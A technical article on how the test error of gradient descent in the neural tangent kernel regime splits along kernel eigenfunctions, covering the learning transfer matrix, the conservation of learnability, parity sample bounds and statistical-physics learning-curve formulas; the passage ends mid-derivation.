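# Generalisation error of gradient descent in the neural tangent kernel regime, split along kernel eigendirections

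## Wide networks, kernels and test error: the background

The generalisation error of a learning method is its error on inputs outside the training data. It is hard to calculate for neural networks in general, but it can be calculated in the idealised case of a very wide network trained on squared loss by gradient descent with very small steps, because such a network behaves like regression with a fixed kernel. The kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how strongly a correction to the output at one input changes the output at another. Each such kernel has its own set of component functions, called eigenfunctions, and the expected error on new inputs is a sum with one term for each eigenfunction. These terms show which components of a target function the network can learn from a few examples and which need so many that, in practice, it never fits them.

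### Regression by gradient flow

The set-up is ordinary regression. Inputs x_1, …, x_n come independently from a distribution p, and each carries a label y_j = f(x_j) + noise, where f is the target function and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². A network with weights θ computes a prediction f̂(x; θ). Training lowers the squared loss

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σ_j (y_j − f̂(x_j; θ))²

by moving the weights against its gradient. Gradient flow is the idealisation with infinitesimal steps, so that the weights follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). The training time t then corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

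The chain rule turns this motion of the weights into a motion of the predictions. At any input x,

d f̂_t(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ_j K_t(x, x_j) (f̂_t(x_j) − y_j), where K_t(x, x′) = ∇f̂_t(x) · ∇f̂_t(x′)

and the gradients are with respect to the weights. K_t is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. If the gradients at x and x_j point in similar directions, a weight change that raises the output at x_j raises it at x as well; if they are orthogonal, an error at x_j has no direct effect on the prediction at x. Nothing so far is approximate, and the equation holds for any differentiable network of any size. The trouble is that K_t depends on the current weights, which depend in turn on the whole course of training up to that moment.

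If the kernel stays fixed during training, however, the vector r of training residuals (prediction minus label) obeys dr/dt = −Kr/n, where K is the Gram matrix, the n-by-n table of kernel values between training inputs. The solution is r_t = exp(−tK/n) r_0, which reduces a non-convex optimisation problem to linear algebra.

### When the kernel stands still

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the NTK and proved that it stays constant during training in an infinite-width limit. They draw each initial weight independently from a standard Gaussian, and each layer divides its weighted sum by the square root of the previous layer's width. The kernel at initialisation is random in a finite network, but as the hidden widths go to infinity it converges to a deterministic kernel that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial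 weights. The kernel then stays at this limit for any finite training time on squared loss.

The proof sends the widths to infinity one layer after another and needs an activation function with a bounded second derivative. That excludes the ReLU, max(0, x), which Jacot and colleagues used in their experiments; they suspected that the smoothness condition only made the proof easier. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restates a later result that covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For a wide enough network, with probability approaching one, the network's prediction stays within any chosen tolerance of the kernel's prediction, at every input and for all times t ≥ 0. The two test errors stay equally close, so the kernel's test error can be used in place of the network's.

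Why should width freeze the kernel? Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, explained it through the weights. When very many weights share the work, each one has to move only a vanishing amount for the output to change by a finite amount. The network therefore stays close enough to its initial weights θ_0 for a first-order Taylor expansion to remain accurate:

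f̂(x; θ) ≈ f̂(x; θ_0) + ∇f̂(x; θ_0) · (θ − θ_0).

This expression is linear in the weights but nonlinear in the input. Its gradient does not depend on θ, so neither does its NTK. For learning rates below a threshold, Lee and colleagues proved that the gap between the network and its linearisation shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. In their experiments with networks of realistic size, a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer closely tracked its linearisation on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. At a fixed width, however, the discrepancy grew with the number of training examples. The limit assumes infinite width and a finite dataset, so a kernel prediction of how error falls with n assumes that the width stays well above n.

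Whether a network trains in the kernel regime, also called the lazy regime, depends on more than its width. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) showed that essentially any parametric model trains this way under a suitable scale factor, if its initial output is close to zero. Conversely, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, point out that even an infinitely wide network can train outside the regime, depending on how the initialisation scale and learning rate vary with width. They add that practical networks often operate far from the kernel limit, with internal features that adapt to the task. A fixed kernel cannot describe that adaptation.

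### Zero at the start, interpolation at the end

The initial output of a wide, randomly initialised network is a random function, Gaussian in the infinite-width limit, and extra width does not make it smaller. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, showed that the fully trained network equals the function that training from zero initial output would have given, plus a leftover. The leftover is the initial function minus the kernel's fit to that function's values at the training inputs. It is zero at those inputs but generally not elsewhere. With noise-free labels and initial functions that average to zero, it adds a separate non-negative term to the expected test error.

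The same paper contains a remedy, antisymmetrical initialisation, which takes two copies of the network with identical starting weights and outputs their difference divided by √2. The initial output is then exactly zero, and the NTK is unchanged because each copy contributes half of it. Theoretical work usually assumes zero initial output because this removes an error term unrelated to the target.

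With a zero start and an invertible Gram matrix, training forever leads to

f̂_∞(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where k(x) is the vector of kernel values K(x, x_j) and y the vector of labels. (At a finite time t the factor I − exp(−tK/n) stands in front of y.) Inserting a training input for x returns its label exactly, hence the name kernel interpolation. Infinitely many functions pass through the same n points. Gradient flow from zero picks the one with the smallest kernel norm, a measure of size that is large for functions the kernel finds it expensive to build. Zhang and colleagues proved that this endpoint is the same for a broad class of regression losses, even though the route there differs. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, falls outside that class.

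Interpolation reproduces the noise in the labels along with the signal. Ridge regression fits the training set less closely to keep the norm smaller. It minimises Σ_j (y_j − g(x_j))² + δ‖g‖² over functions g, where ‖g‖ is the kernel norm and δ the ridge. The solution is k(x)ᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹y, and interpolation is its limit as δ goes to zero. Early stopping has a similar effect, with stopping at time t acting roughly like a ridge of n/t. Li and colleagues report that, as the training set grows, the two methods' errors fall at the same rate, except on very smooth targets, where ridge regression stops benefiting from the extra smoothness.

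### Eigenfunctions, with a circle as the example

An eigenfunction φ_i of the kernel, with eigenvalue λ_i, is a function that averaging against the kernel reproduces up to a constant factor:

∫ K(x, x′) φ_i(x′) p(x′) dx′ = λ_i φ_i(x).

The eigenfunctions are orthonormal under the input distribution p, meaning that the average of φ_i(x)φ_j(x) over inputs is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Mercer's theorem (1909) expands the kernel as K(x, x′) = Σ_i λ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(x′). The squared kernel norm of a function is the sum of its squared coefficients in this basis, each divided by the matching λ_i, so a coefficient of a given size adds more to the norm when its eigenvalue is small. The definition of the eigenfunctions involves p, so the same network has different eigenfunctions on different data.

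The simplest case is inputs spread evenly around a circle. The NTK of a wide fully connected network does not change when both inputs rotate together, so on the circle it depends only on the angle between them. Averaging against such a kernel is a convolution, whose eigenfunctions are the constant function and the waves √2 cos kθ and √2 sin kθ. The sine and cosine of each frequency k share an eigenvalue. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated these eigenvalues for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, bias terms and fixed output weights. From k = 2 upwards, they are proportional to 1/k² for odd k and to (k² + 1)/(k² − 1)² for even k, which quickly approaches 1/k² as k grows.

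Depth changes the NTK's eigenvalues more than its eigenfunctions. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) reports numerical eigenfunctions for the NTK of a network of depth 10. When the inputs are spread evenly around the circle, the eigenfunctions are again sines and cosines, and the eigenvalues again fall as the frequency rises, though more gently at low frequencies than in shallow networks. When the inputs are denser in some parts of the circle than in others, the eigenfunctions are no longer pure waves, and their local frequency varies from place to place.

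With plentiful data the error along φ_i shrinks as exp(−λ_i t), so directions with small eigenvalues are learned slowly, and eigenvalues proportional to 1/k² imply a training time that grows as k². Basri and colleagues tested this by training networks on one wave at a time, sampled at 1,001 points, and counting the epochs until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. The fitted exponent of k was 1.94 for a shallow network with biases, 1.94 for one with five hidden layers and 2.11 for a residual network with ten. The last two have 256 units per layer, which is narrow by the standards of the theory, so the agreement is closer than the theorems would lead one to expect.

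This tendency is called spectral bias. Gradient descent learns directions with large eigenvalues in less training time and from fewer examples. The experiment on single waves tests only the claim about training time. Testing the claim about examples requires a way to measure the test error in each direction separately.

### The split of the test risk

Because the eigenfunctions form a basis, both the target and the prediction have expansions in them:

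f(x) = Σ_i v_i φ_i(x), f̂(x) = Σ_i v̂_i φ_i(x).

The number v_i is the target coefficient in direction i, and v_i² is the target's power there. Fix a training set and average the squared error over new inputs. Multiplying out the square gives

E_x[(f̂(x) − f(x))²] = Σ_i Σ_j (v̂_i − v_i)(v̂_j − v_j) E_x[φ_i(x)φ_j(x)].

By orthonormality every term with i ≠ j is zero, and what remains is Σ_i (v̂_i − v_i)². A fresh test label carries its own noise, independent of the prediction, which adds σ². Averaging over training sets, meaning over both the random inputs and the label noise, yields the central identity:

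test risk = Σ_i E[(v̂_i − v_i)²] + σ².

For example, let the target on the circle have coefficient 1 on √2 cos θ and 0.5 on √2 cos 3θ. Suppose that training on some sample gives coefficients 0.9 and 0.1 on those two waves and a stray 0.2 on √2 sin 5θ. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04, for a total of 0.21 before noise. Most of the error comes from the part of cos 3θ that the network has not yet fitted. The stray wave also adds error, although the target has no sin 5θ component.

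Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, built their theory on this identity, using a notation that rescales each coefficient by the square root of its eigenvalue. The identity holds in any complete orthonormal basis and for any predictor with finite squared error, including networks of any width. The kernel's eigenbasis is the useful choice because each term is then well approximated by a formula in its own λ_i and v_i and a few quantities common to all directions.

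When the kernel has zero eigenvalues, the basis is complete only if it includes the eigenfunctions with eigenvalue zero. A kernel predictor is a weighted sum of the functions K(x, x_j) and has no component along these eigenfunctions, so the error in each of their directions is v_i² regardless of the number of training examples.

Each term of the sum separates further:

E[(v̂_i − v_i)²] = (E[v̂_i] − v_i)² + Var(v̂_i).

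The squared bias on the left of the sum measures what the average trained predictor leaves unfitted or gets systematically wrong. The variance measures how much the coefficient varies from one training set to the next. Label noise causes some of this variation, but noise-free training sets with different inputs also lead to different predictions. Conventions vary, and *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021), the source of the coefficients v_i and v̂_i above, counts σ² as part of the total bias.

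### Gram eigenvectors are something else

The kernel's eigenfunctions are easily confused with the Gram matrix's eigenvectors, and much of the literature uses similar symbols for both. An eigenfunction has a value at every possible input, whereas a Gram eigenvector has n entries, one per training input, and changes with the training sample. Simon and colleagues use a toy problem that shows the difference, in which the inputs are ten points on a circle. A rotation-invariant kernel on this domain has ten eigenfunctions. If the training set contains three of the points, the Gram matrix has three eigenvectors, which cannot be matched one-to-one with the ten eigenfunctions. For large samples, the leading Gram eigenvalues divided by n approach the leading λ_i, but the small ones can be very poor estimates of the corresponding λ_i.

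Basri and colleagues found that without bias terms, the kernel of their shallow network has eigenvalue zero at every odd frequency from 3 upwards, so the network cannot represent cos 3θ. Yet because of aliasing, the Gram matrix on a finite sample has an eigenvector that looks just like cos 3θ, with a small positive eigenvalue. At 51 equally spaced angles, cos 48θ takes the same values as cos 3θ, and 48 is even, so the kernel can fit the samples with cos 48θ instead. When they fitted 51 samples of cos 3θ with a bias-free network, training only the output weights, the network matched every sample using only even frequencies, but oscillated widely between the samples. The fit is perfect along the Gram eigenvectors, but the test risk still includes all of the target's power at frequency 3, and the spurious high frequencies add to it.

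Jacot and colleagues defined their eigendirections with respect to the training sample, so their result that the error along direction i decays as exp(−λ_i t) applies to error on the training data. On a batch of 512 handwritten MNIST digits, they found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, the first belonging to a nearly constant function. Error along the second direction therefore takes about 42 times as long to decay as error along the first. The decay rate alone does not determine how well the fit along that direction generalises to digits outside the batch.

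### Where the idea comes from

The link between eigenvalues and average error comes from Gaussian-process regression and is about twenty years older than the NTK. Gaussian-process regression is a Bayesian method that treats the unknown function as a random draw with a given covariance C(x, x′). Its best prediction has the same formula as kernel ridge regression, with C as the kernel and the assumed noise variance as the ridge. Opper and Vivarelli (1998), in *General Bounds on Bayes Errors for Regression with Gaussian Processes*, derived bounds on the method's average error. Sollich and Halees, in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, aimed for a closer approximation to the actual curve of error against n. They started from an exact expression in the eigenvalues of C and the values of its eigenfunctions at the training inputs, then approximated the average over training sets by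 tracking what changes when one example is added.

That work assumed that the target was drawn from the process the model assumes, which is rarely true of real targets. Sollich dropped this assumption in *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* and found that, for high-dimensional inputs, the error falls in stages separated by plateaus as the model learns the target's components one eigenvalue at a time. The components not yet learned act like additional noise.

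The NTK connected this body of theory to neural networks. Jacot and colleagues noted that the fully trained wide network, averaged over random initialisations, makes the same prediction as a Gaussian process with the NTK as its covariance. Lee and colleagues showed that the spread of trained networks around this average does not generally match the posterior uncertainty of a Bayesian model, but the average is enough to calculate test error when the network's output starts at zero. In 2020 Bordelon and colleagues applied Sollich's approximation to the NTK and also derived the same equations by a method from statistical physics. Sollich had already calculated the total error for mismatched models. Bordelon and colleagues calculated the error of each eigenfunction separately, for an arbitrary target and with the ridge allowed to go to zero, which corresponds to a fully trained network.

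## What can be shown exactly for any training set

Sollich's formulas, and those that Bordelon and colleagues built on them, approximate an average over training sets. For any given training inputs, the algebra of a fixed kernel is enough to derive exactly the coefficient that gradient flow learns in each direction, and a limit on how many directions n examples can cover.

### Unlimited data

Suppose first that the training set is so large that it reproduces the whole input distribution. The sum over examples in the gradient-flow equation then becomes an average over p, and the label noise averages out:

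d f̂_t(x)/dt = −∫ K(x, x′) (f̂_t(x′) − f(x′)) p(x′) dx′.

Averaging φ_i against the kernel multiplies it by λ_i, so expanding both functions in the eigenfunctions leaves a separate equation for each coefficient, dv̂_i/dt = −λ_i(v̂_i − v_i). From a zero start the solution is

v̂_i(t) = (1 − exp(−λ_i t)) v_i.

No direction affects any other. Gradient flow eventually learns every direction with a positive eigenvalue in full, so the only error left after infinite training is the target's power in directions with eigenvalue zero. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) similarly concludes that, for networks whose kernel changes as they train on random mini-batches, the error remaining after convergence concentrates near the directions with eigenvalue zero.

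### The transfer matrix

With n examples and a zero start, the training residuals are r_t = −exp(−tK/n) y. Putting them into the equation for the prediction at an arbitrary input x gives d f̂_t(x)/dt = (1/n) k(x)ᵀ exp(−tK/n) y, and integrating from 0 to t gives

f̂_t(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − exp(−tK/n)) y.

This is the predictor that, in the theorem Li and colleagues restate, a wide enough ReLU network follows at all times.

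Mercer's expansion turns this into a statement about eigenfunctions. Write φ_i(X) for the vector of values that φ_i takes at the n training inputs. Then k(x) = Σ_i λ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(X), and the coefficient of φ_i in the prediction is λ_i φ_i(X)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − exp(−tK/n)) y. Noise-free labels are themselves a sum over directions, y = Σ_j v_j φ_j(X), so

v̂_i = Σ_j T_ij v_j, where T_ij = λ_i φ_i(X)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − exp(−tK/n)) φ_j(X).

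Simon and colleagues call T the learning transfer matrix and define it for ridge regression, with (K + δI)⁻¹ in place of K⁻¹(I − exp(−tK/n)). The matrix depends on the kernel, the training inputs and the amount of regularisation, but not on the target, so the same T gives the learned coefficients for every target. Label noise adds a random term with mean zero to each v̂_i and leaves T unchanged. Without noise, the squared error in direction i on this training set is exactly (v_i − Σ_j T_ij v_j)².

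The diagonal entry T_ii is the fraction of v_i that the prediction recovers. An off-diagonal entry T_ij is the amount of φ_i that appears in the prediction for each unit of φ_j in the target. If the vectors φ_i(X) were mutually orthogonal, with squared length n, the off-diagonal entries would vanish and the formula for unlimited data would hold. But at most n non-zero vectors with n entries can be mutually orthogonal, and a kernel usually has many more than n eigenfunctions, so some directions have to overlap on a finite sample.

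A small case can be worked by hand. Take ten equally spaced points on a circle as the whole input space, with a rotation-invariant kernel. Its ten eigenfunctions are the constant, √2 cos kθ and √2 sin kθ for k from 1 to 4, and cos 5θ, which alternates between 1 and −1. Now train on every second point. At those five angles, all multiples of 72°, cos 4θ takes exactly the same values as cos θ. The two targets produce identical labels, and both lead to the prediction

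(1 − exp(−(λ_1 + λ_4)t)) × (λ_1 √2 cos θ + λ_4 √2 cos 4θ)/(λ_1 + λ_4).

Suppose that λ_1 is nine times λ_4. The fully trained prediction then has coefficient 0.9 on √2 cos θ and 0.1 on √2 cos 4θ. If the target is √2 cos θ, the squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the target is √2 cos 4θ, the squared error is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting zero everywhere. This happens because training puts nearly all of the target in the wrong direction. For this second target, the coefficient on √2 cos 4θ would approach 1 at rate λ_4 with unlimited data, but here it approaches 0.1 at rate λ_1 + λ_4, which is ten times as fast.

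This asymmetry holds on every training set and at every time, because K⁻¹(I − exp(−tK/n)) is symmetric and so T_ij/λ_i = T_ji/λ_j. Target power therefore leaks from a direction with a small eigenvalue into one with a large eigenvalue much more than the other way round, in exact proportion to the eigenvalues. The bias-free network that Basri and colleagues fitted to samples of cos 3θ is the extreme case, because λ_i, and hence T_ii, is zero in the target's own direction.

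### The conservation law

Simon and colleagues call the diagonal entry T_ii the learnability of φ_i on the given training set. (For a general target f whose mean square is 1, learnability is the average of f(x)f̂(x) over inputs.) They proved that for kernel interpolation the learnabilities of all the eigenfunctions add up to n. The proof is one line long:

Σ_i T_ii = Σ_i λ_i φ_i(X)ᵀ K⁻¹ φ_i(X) = tr(K⁻¹ Σ_i λ_i φ_i(X) φ_i(X)ᵀ) = tr(K⁻¹K) = n.

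The second step uses aᵀMa = tr(M aaᵀ), and the third uses Mercer's expansion to replace the inner sum with the Gram matrix K. With a ridge δ, the same steps give tr(K(K + δI)⁻¹) = Σ_j s_j/(s_j + δ), where the s_j are the eigenvalues of K. Each of the n terms is below 1, so the sum is below n.

Nothing changes for gradient flow stopped at time t, except the matrix in the middle:

Σ_i T_ii = tr(I − exp(−tK/n)) = Σ_j (1 − exp(−t s_j/n)).

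The total starts at zero, rises throughout training and approaches n as t goes to infinity. Since 1 − exp(−a) is never more than a, the total at time t is at most t times the average of K(x_j, x_j) over the training inputs. Early in training, the training time therefore limits the total, and adding examples cannot raise that limit.

In the example on the circle, cos θ and cos 4θ have learnabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at the end of training, which sum to 1. The other eight eigenfunctions also form pairs whose learnabilities sum to 1 (the constant with cos 5θ, cos 2θ with cos 3θ, sin θ with sin 4θ, and sin 2θ with sin 3θ). The total over all five pairs is therefore 5, the number of training points.

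The law has a geometric explanation. Interpolating a function that is already an interpolant on the same inputs returns it unchanged, so for interpolation T is a projection onto the space spanned by the n functions K(x, x_j). The trace of a projection is the dimension of the space it projects onto. A trace does not depend on the basis, so the learnabilities add up to n over any complete orthonormal basis, not only the eigenfunctions. The proof requires only an invertible Gram matrix. The inputs need not be random and n need not be large. The proof also doesn't use the Gaussian-features assumption, which the average-case theory relies on, that eigenfunction values at random inputs behave like independent Gaussian numbers.

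Simon and colleagues also proved that each T_ii lies between 0 and 1, that adding a training point never lowers it, and that adding a ridge never raises it. They showed too that increasing λ_i while holding the other eigenvalues fixed cannot lower T_ii or raise any other diagonal entry. Because the total is also fixed, a change of architecture can only move learnability from some directions to others. *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021) therefore presents the law as a no-free-lunch theorem for kernel regression. This version needs only one basis, whereas the classical theorem averages over all possible target functions, most of which look like white noise, and so is of little use for a particular problem.

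A target with low learnability must have a high error. For the target φ_i, the squared error without noise is (1 − T_ii)² plus the sum of T_ki² over all other directions k, so it is at least (1 − T_ii)². The conservation law therefore implies that a kernel with n examples must have a high error on most targets in any large orthogonal set. The law does not determine which ones. A kernel might give n directions a learnability close to 1 and the rest a learnability close to 0, or it might spread the same total over thousands of directions.

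### The law on trained networks

Simon and colleagues checked the sum on the ten-point circle. They fixed a training set, used each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target, and measured its learnability from the resulting prediction. They did this for regression with the NTK and for wide networks trained by gradient descent, subtracting each network's initial output so that its predictions started at zero. The networks were fully connected, with ReLU or tanh activations and one or four hidden layers. The ten learnabilities added up to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for the trained networks.

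The kernel half of this experiment was almost certain to come out as it did, because it checks a theorem numerically. The network half is a real test, because the results from ten separately trained networks of finite width need not add up to a fixed total unless the networks behave much like kernel regression. The test is small, however, with only ten possible inputs and one run per eigenfunction. Simon and colleagues' comparisons on larger problems test the approximate theory rather than this identity.

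### How many examples a kernel needs

The dimension count behind the conservation law applies well beyond regression. A kernel method of any kind outputs a weighted sum of the functions K(x, x_j), so its prediction lies in a space W of dimension at most n. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, takes N orthonormal targets and asks how close W can come to them on average. The best approximation to φ_i within W misses by 1 minus the squared length of φ_i's projection onto W. Added up over the N targets, those squared lengths come to at most n, so the average error is at least 1 − n/N. To guarantee an error of at most ε on every one of the targets, a kernel method therefore needs

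n ≥ (1 − ε)N.

The result holds for any loss and any way of choosing the method's weights. It also holds for hand-picked inputs, provided that the choice does not depend on the target.

Parities show how severe this can be. Let the inputs be strings of d numbers, each 1 or −1, with all 2^d strings equally likely. The parity of a subset S of positions is the product of the entries in those positions. The 2^d parities form an orthonormal basis, so Hsu's bound requires (1 − ε)2^d examples to learn every one of them to error ε. For d = 21 and ε = 0.25, that is 1,572,864 examples, or three-quarters of all possible inputs. Hsu points out that efficient algorithms that are not kernel methods need only a number of examples polynomial in d to learn any parity, if the learner may choose its inputs in advance.

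But the count does not show which parities are hard. For a single function, it gives n ≥ 1 − ε, which holds for any non-empty training set. A bound for the full parity, the product of all d input entries, has to use the kernel's eigenvalues.

Yang and Salman (2019) proved in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* that, on these inputs, the parities are the eigenfunctions of the NTK of any fully connected network, and that the eigenvalue depends only on the size k of the subset. They also proved that the eigenvalues never increase with k within the odd sizes (λ_1 ≥ λ_3 ≥ λ_5 ≥ ...) or within the even sizes. If d is odd, none of the 2^(d−1) parities of odd size therefore has a smaller eigenvalue than the full parity.

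From here, Simon and colleagues use their approximate formula for average learnability, λ_i/(λ_i + κ) with a constant κ common to all directions, to conclude that the full parity also has the lowest learnability of that group. Their exact results are enough, though. Lower the eigenvalues of the other odd parities until they all equal λ_d, and lower those of the even parities towards zero. None of this can reduce the learnability of the full parity, because lowering a competitor's eigenvalue never hurts. The kernel that remains links an input x only to itself and to its mirror image −x, and a short calculation shows that all 2^(d−1) odd parities now have the same learnability. Their total is at most n, so each has at most n/2^(d−1). Hence, for every training set of n distinct inputs,

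error on the full parity ≥ (1 − n/2^(d−1))²,

as long as n is below 2^(d−1). Reaching an error of ε takes at least 2^(d−1)(1 − √ε) examples. For d = 21 and ε = 0.25 this comes to 1,048,576 × 0.5 = 524,288, a quarter of all possible inputs. Two more entries in the string would multiply the number by four. A ridge or early stopping cannot help, since both only lower the learnability, and label noise only adds to the expected error.

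Simon and colleagues state the result for all rotation-invariant kernels, extending a 2006 result for Gaussian kernels. This is slightly too broad if "rotation-invariant" covers every kernel that depends only on the inner product of two such strings. For example, the product of all the entries of x and x′ is such a kernel, because its value depends only on the number of positions where the strings differ. Its only eigenfunction with a positive eigenvalue is the full parity, so the kernel learns that function perfectly from a single example. The bound holds for kernels that satisfy the ordering, including the NTK of every fully connected network.

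The bound also does not apply to networks outside the kernel regime. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) that gradient descent on ordinary networks can learn the full parity efficiently when the initial weights are random signs. It no longer can when Gaussian noise of a large enough constant size is added to those weights. So a network can avoid the exponential scaling, but whether it does depends on the distribution of its initial weights.

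### An upper bound from the labels

All of these results limit learning from above: they show that the error must be at least so large. A guarantee in the opposite direction comes from Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. They studied a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, training only the hidden weights, on inputs of length 1 and labels between −1 and 1. The loss on new inputs can be any function with values between 0 and 1 that is zero for a correct prediction and changes no faster than the prediction does, such as the absolute error capped at 1. If the network is wide enough, starts with small enough weights and trains for long enough, then with high probability its expected loss on new inputs is at most

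√(2 yᵀK⁻¹y / n),

plus a smaller correction that also shrinks as n grows.

The quantity yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared kernel norm of the function that interpolates the labels. Its square root is approximately the distance the weights move during training, and the proof uses that distance. A network whose weights stay close to their starting point can represent only a limited set of functions. Arora and colleagues bounded how well that set can fit random signs, a standard measure of how badly a method can overfit, and derived the bound on the test loss from this. The leading term does not depend on the network's width.

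For some targets, yᵀK⁻¹y stays bounded as the number of examples n grows, so the guarantee falls as 1/√n. Arora and colleagues showed this for α(βᵀx)^p, where β is a fixed vector and p is 1 or an even number, by proving that √(yᵀK⁻¹y) is at most 3p|α|‖β‖^p. The result also holds for sums of such functions. It does not cover odd powers of 3 or more, which is consistent with the zero eigenvalues that Basri and colleagues found for bias-free networks.

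The guarantee is empty for random labels, as it should be. If each label is set to 1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, the expected value of yᵀK⁻¹y is tr(K⁻¹). Every diagonal entry of this network's Gram matrix is ½, so tr(K⁻¹) is at least 2n. The leading term is then about 2 or more, while the loss cannot exceed 1. In experiments on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Arora and colleagues replaced a growing share of the true labels with random ones, and the leading term rose almost in step with the test error. The Gram eigenvectors u_j explain why, since yᵀK⁻¹y = Σ_j (u_jᵀy)²/s_j. True labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues s_j, which add little to this sum, whereas random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. The same projections determine the training speed, so true labels are also faster to fit.

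If the target is a single eigenfunction φ_i and there is no noise, yᵀK⁻¹y equals T_ii/λ_i exactly, with T_ii taken at the end of training. The leading term of the bound is then √(2T_ii/(nλ_i)). For a direction that the network learns almost completely, this term drops below 1 once n exceeds about 2/λ_i. This threshold is useful as a sufficient number of examples, and it correctly reflects spectral bias because it is larger for smaller eigenvalues. If the target has several components, yᵀK⁻¹y combines them into one number, so the bound cannot show which eigenfunctions account for the remaining error.

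The transfer matrix does show this, but computing the error in each direction from T requires the kernel's eigenfunctions and the target's coefficients, which for a real dataset can only be estimated from a larger sample. The bound of Arora and colleagues needs only the training inputs and their labels, so it cannot distinguish between targets that agree on the training points. For example, √2 cos θ and √2 cos 4θ have the same labels at the five training points on the circle and hence the same value of yᵀK⁻¹y, 1/(λ_1 + λ_4), although the squared error is 0.02 for the first and 1.62 for the second.

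## The average error in each direction: the statistical-physics formula

The error averaged over training sets is much easier to calculate than the exact error for one training set. To a good approximation, the average depends only on the eigenvalues λ_i, the target's power v_i² in each direction, the noise variance σ², the ridge δ and the number of examples n.

### The formula

The calculation begins with the effective regularisation κ, the positive number that satisfies

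Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + δ/κ = n.

The average learnability of direction i and the test risk are then

L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ),

test risk = E₀ (Σ_i (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ²), where E₀ = n/(n − Σ_i L_i²).

Simon and colleagues write the result in this form. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) gives an equivalent formula, but its κ is n times the one used here and it defines the error without the noise on test labels.

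κ acts as a threshold on the eigenvalues. Learnability is close to 1 for directions with eigenvalues far above κ and close to 0 for those far below it. At λ_i = κ, training recovers half of the coefficient on average. As n grows, κ falls and more directions lie above it. Without a ridge, the equation for κ makes the learnabilities add up to n, which is the average form of the conservation law from the previous section. With a ridge δ, they add up to n − δ/κ.

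The equation for κ generally has to be solved numerically. Simon and colleagues found a nearly explicit solution through an analogy with the free Fermi gas, a physics model in which each energy level holds at most one particle. The learnability of a direction corresponds to the probability that a level is occupied, and n to the number of particles. Without a ridge, the analogy gives κ ≈ m_n/m_(n−1), where m_n is the sum of all products of n different eigenvalues. For N equal eigenvalues λ, this ratio is λ(N − n + 1)/n, whereas the equation gives λ(N − n)/n, so the two agree closely unless n is near N.

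The average learned coefficient is L_i v_i, so the squared bias is Σ(1 − L_i)²v_i². The factor E₀ accounts for the variance. It is called the overfitting factor because it equals the risk of a model trained on labels that are pure noise of variance 1. When the n units of learnability are spread thinly over many directions, ΣL_i² is much smaller than n and E₀ is close to 1. E₀ becomes very large when n directions have a learnability close to 1 and the rest have almost none, which Simon and colleagues describe as overconfidence that the target lies in the top n directions.

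The theory also predicts that the average squared error on the training labels is the test risk multiplied by (δ/(nκ))². Without a ridge, this error is zero because the model interpolates the training labels.

### Three derivations and one assumption

Bordelon and colleagues derived the formula for noise-free labels in two ways. The first follows Sollich in adding one example at a time. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues and Φ the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is φ_i(x_j). The vector of coefficient errors is then exactly

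v̂ − v = −GΛ⁻¹v, where G = (Λ⁻¹ + ΦΦᵀ/δ)⁻¹.

Before any data arrive, G equals Λ and the error is the whole target. A new example, whose eigenfunction values form the vector φ, changes G to

G − GφφᵀG/(δ + φᵀGφ).

This update is exact too, but its average over random inputs is hard to calculate, so Bordelon and colleagues averaged the numerator and the denominator separately. The average of φφᵀ is the identity matrix by orthonormality, so the numerator becomes G² and the denominator becomes δ + tr G. They then treated n as a continuous variable, which turns the update into a differential equation. Its solution for the average G is a diagonal matrix with entries κL_i, where κ = (δ + tr G)/n. The trace is then κΣL_i, so this definition of κ is the same as the equation at the start of the section.

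Their second derivation uses the replica method from the physics of disordered materials, and Canatar and colleagues extended it to noisy labels and to targets that the kernel cannot represent. The method treats the training loss as an energy and draws the weights at random with probability proportional to exp(−β × energy). As β goes to infinity, this distribution concentrates on the ridge-regression solution. The test error is a derivative of log Z, where Z is the constant that normalises the distribution, so finding the average test error requires averaging log Z over training sets. Averaging Z^m for a whole number m is easier, because Z^m describes m copies of the model trained on the same data. The method calculates this average for whole m and then extends the result to m → 0, where (Z^m − 1)/m becomes log Z. It assumes that the copies are statistically interchangeable and that n is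 large.

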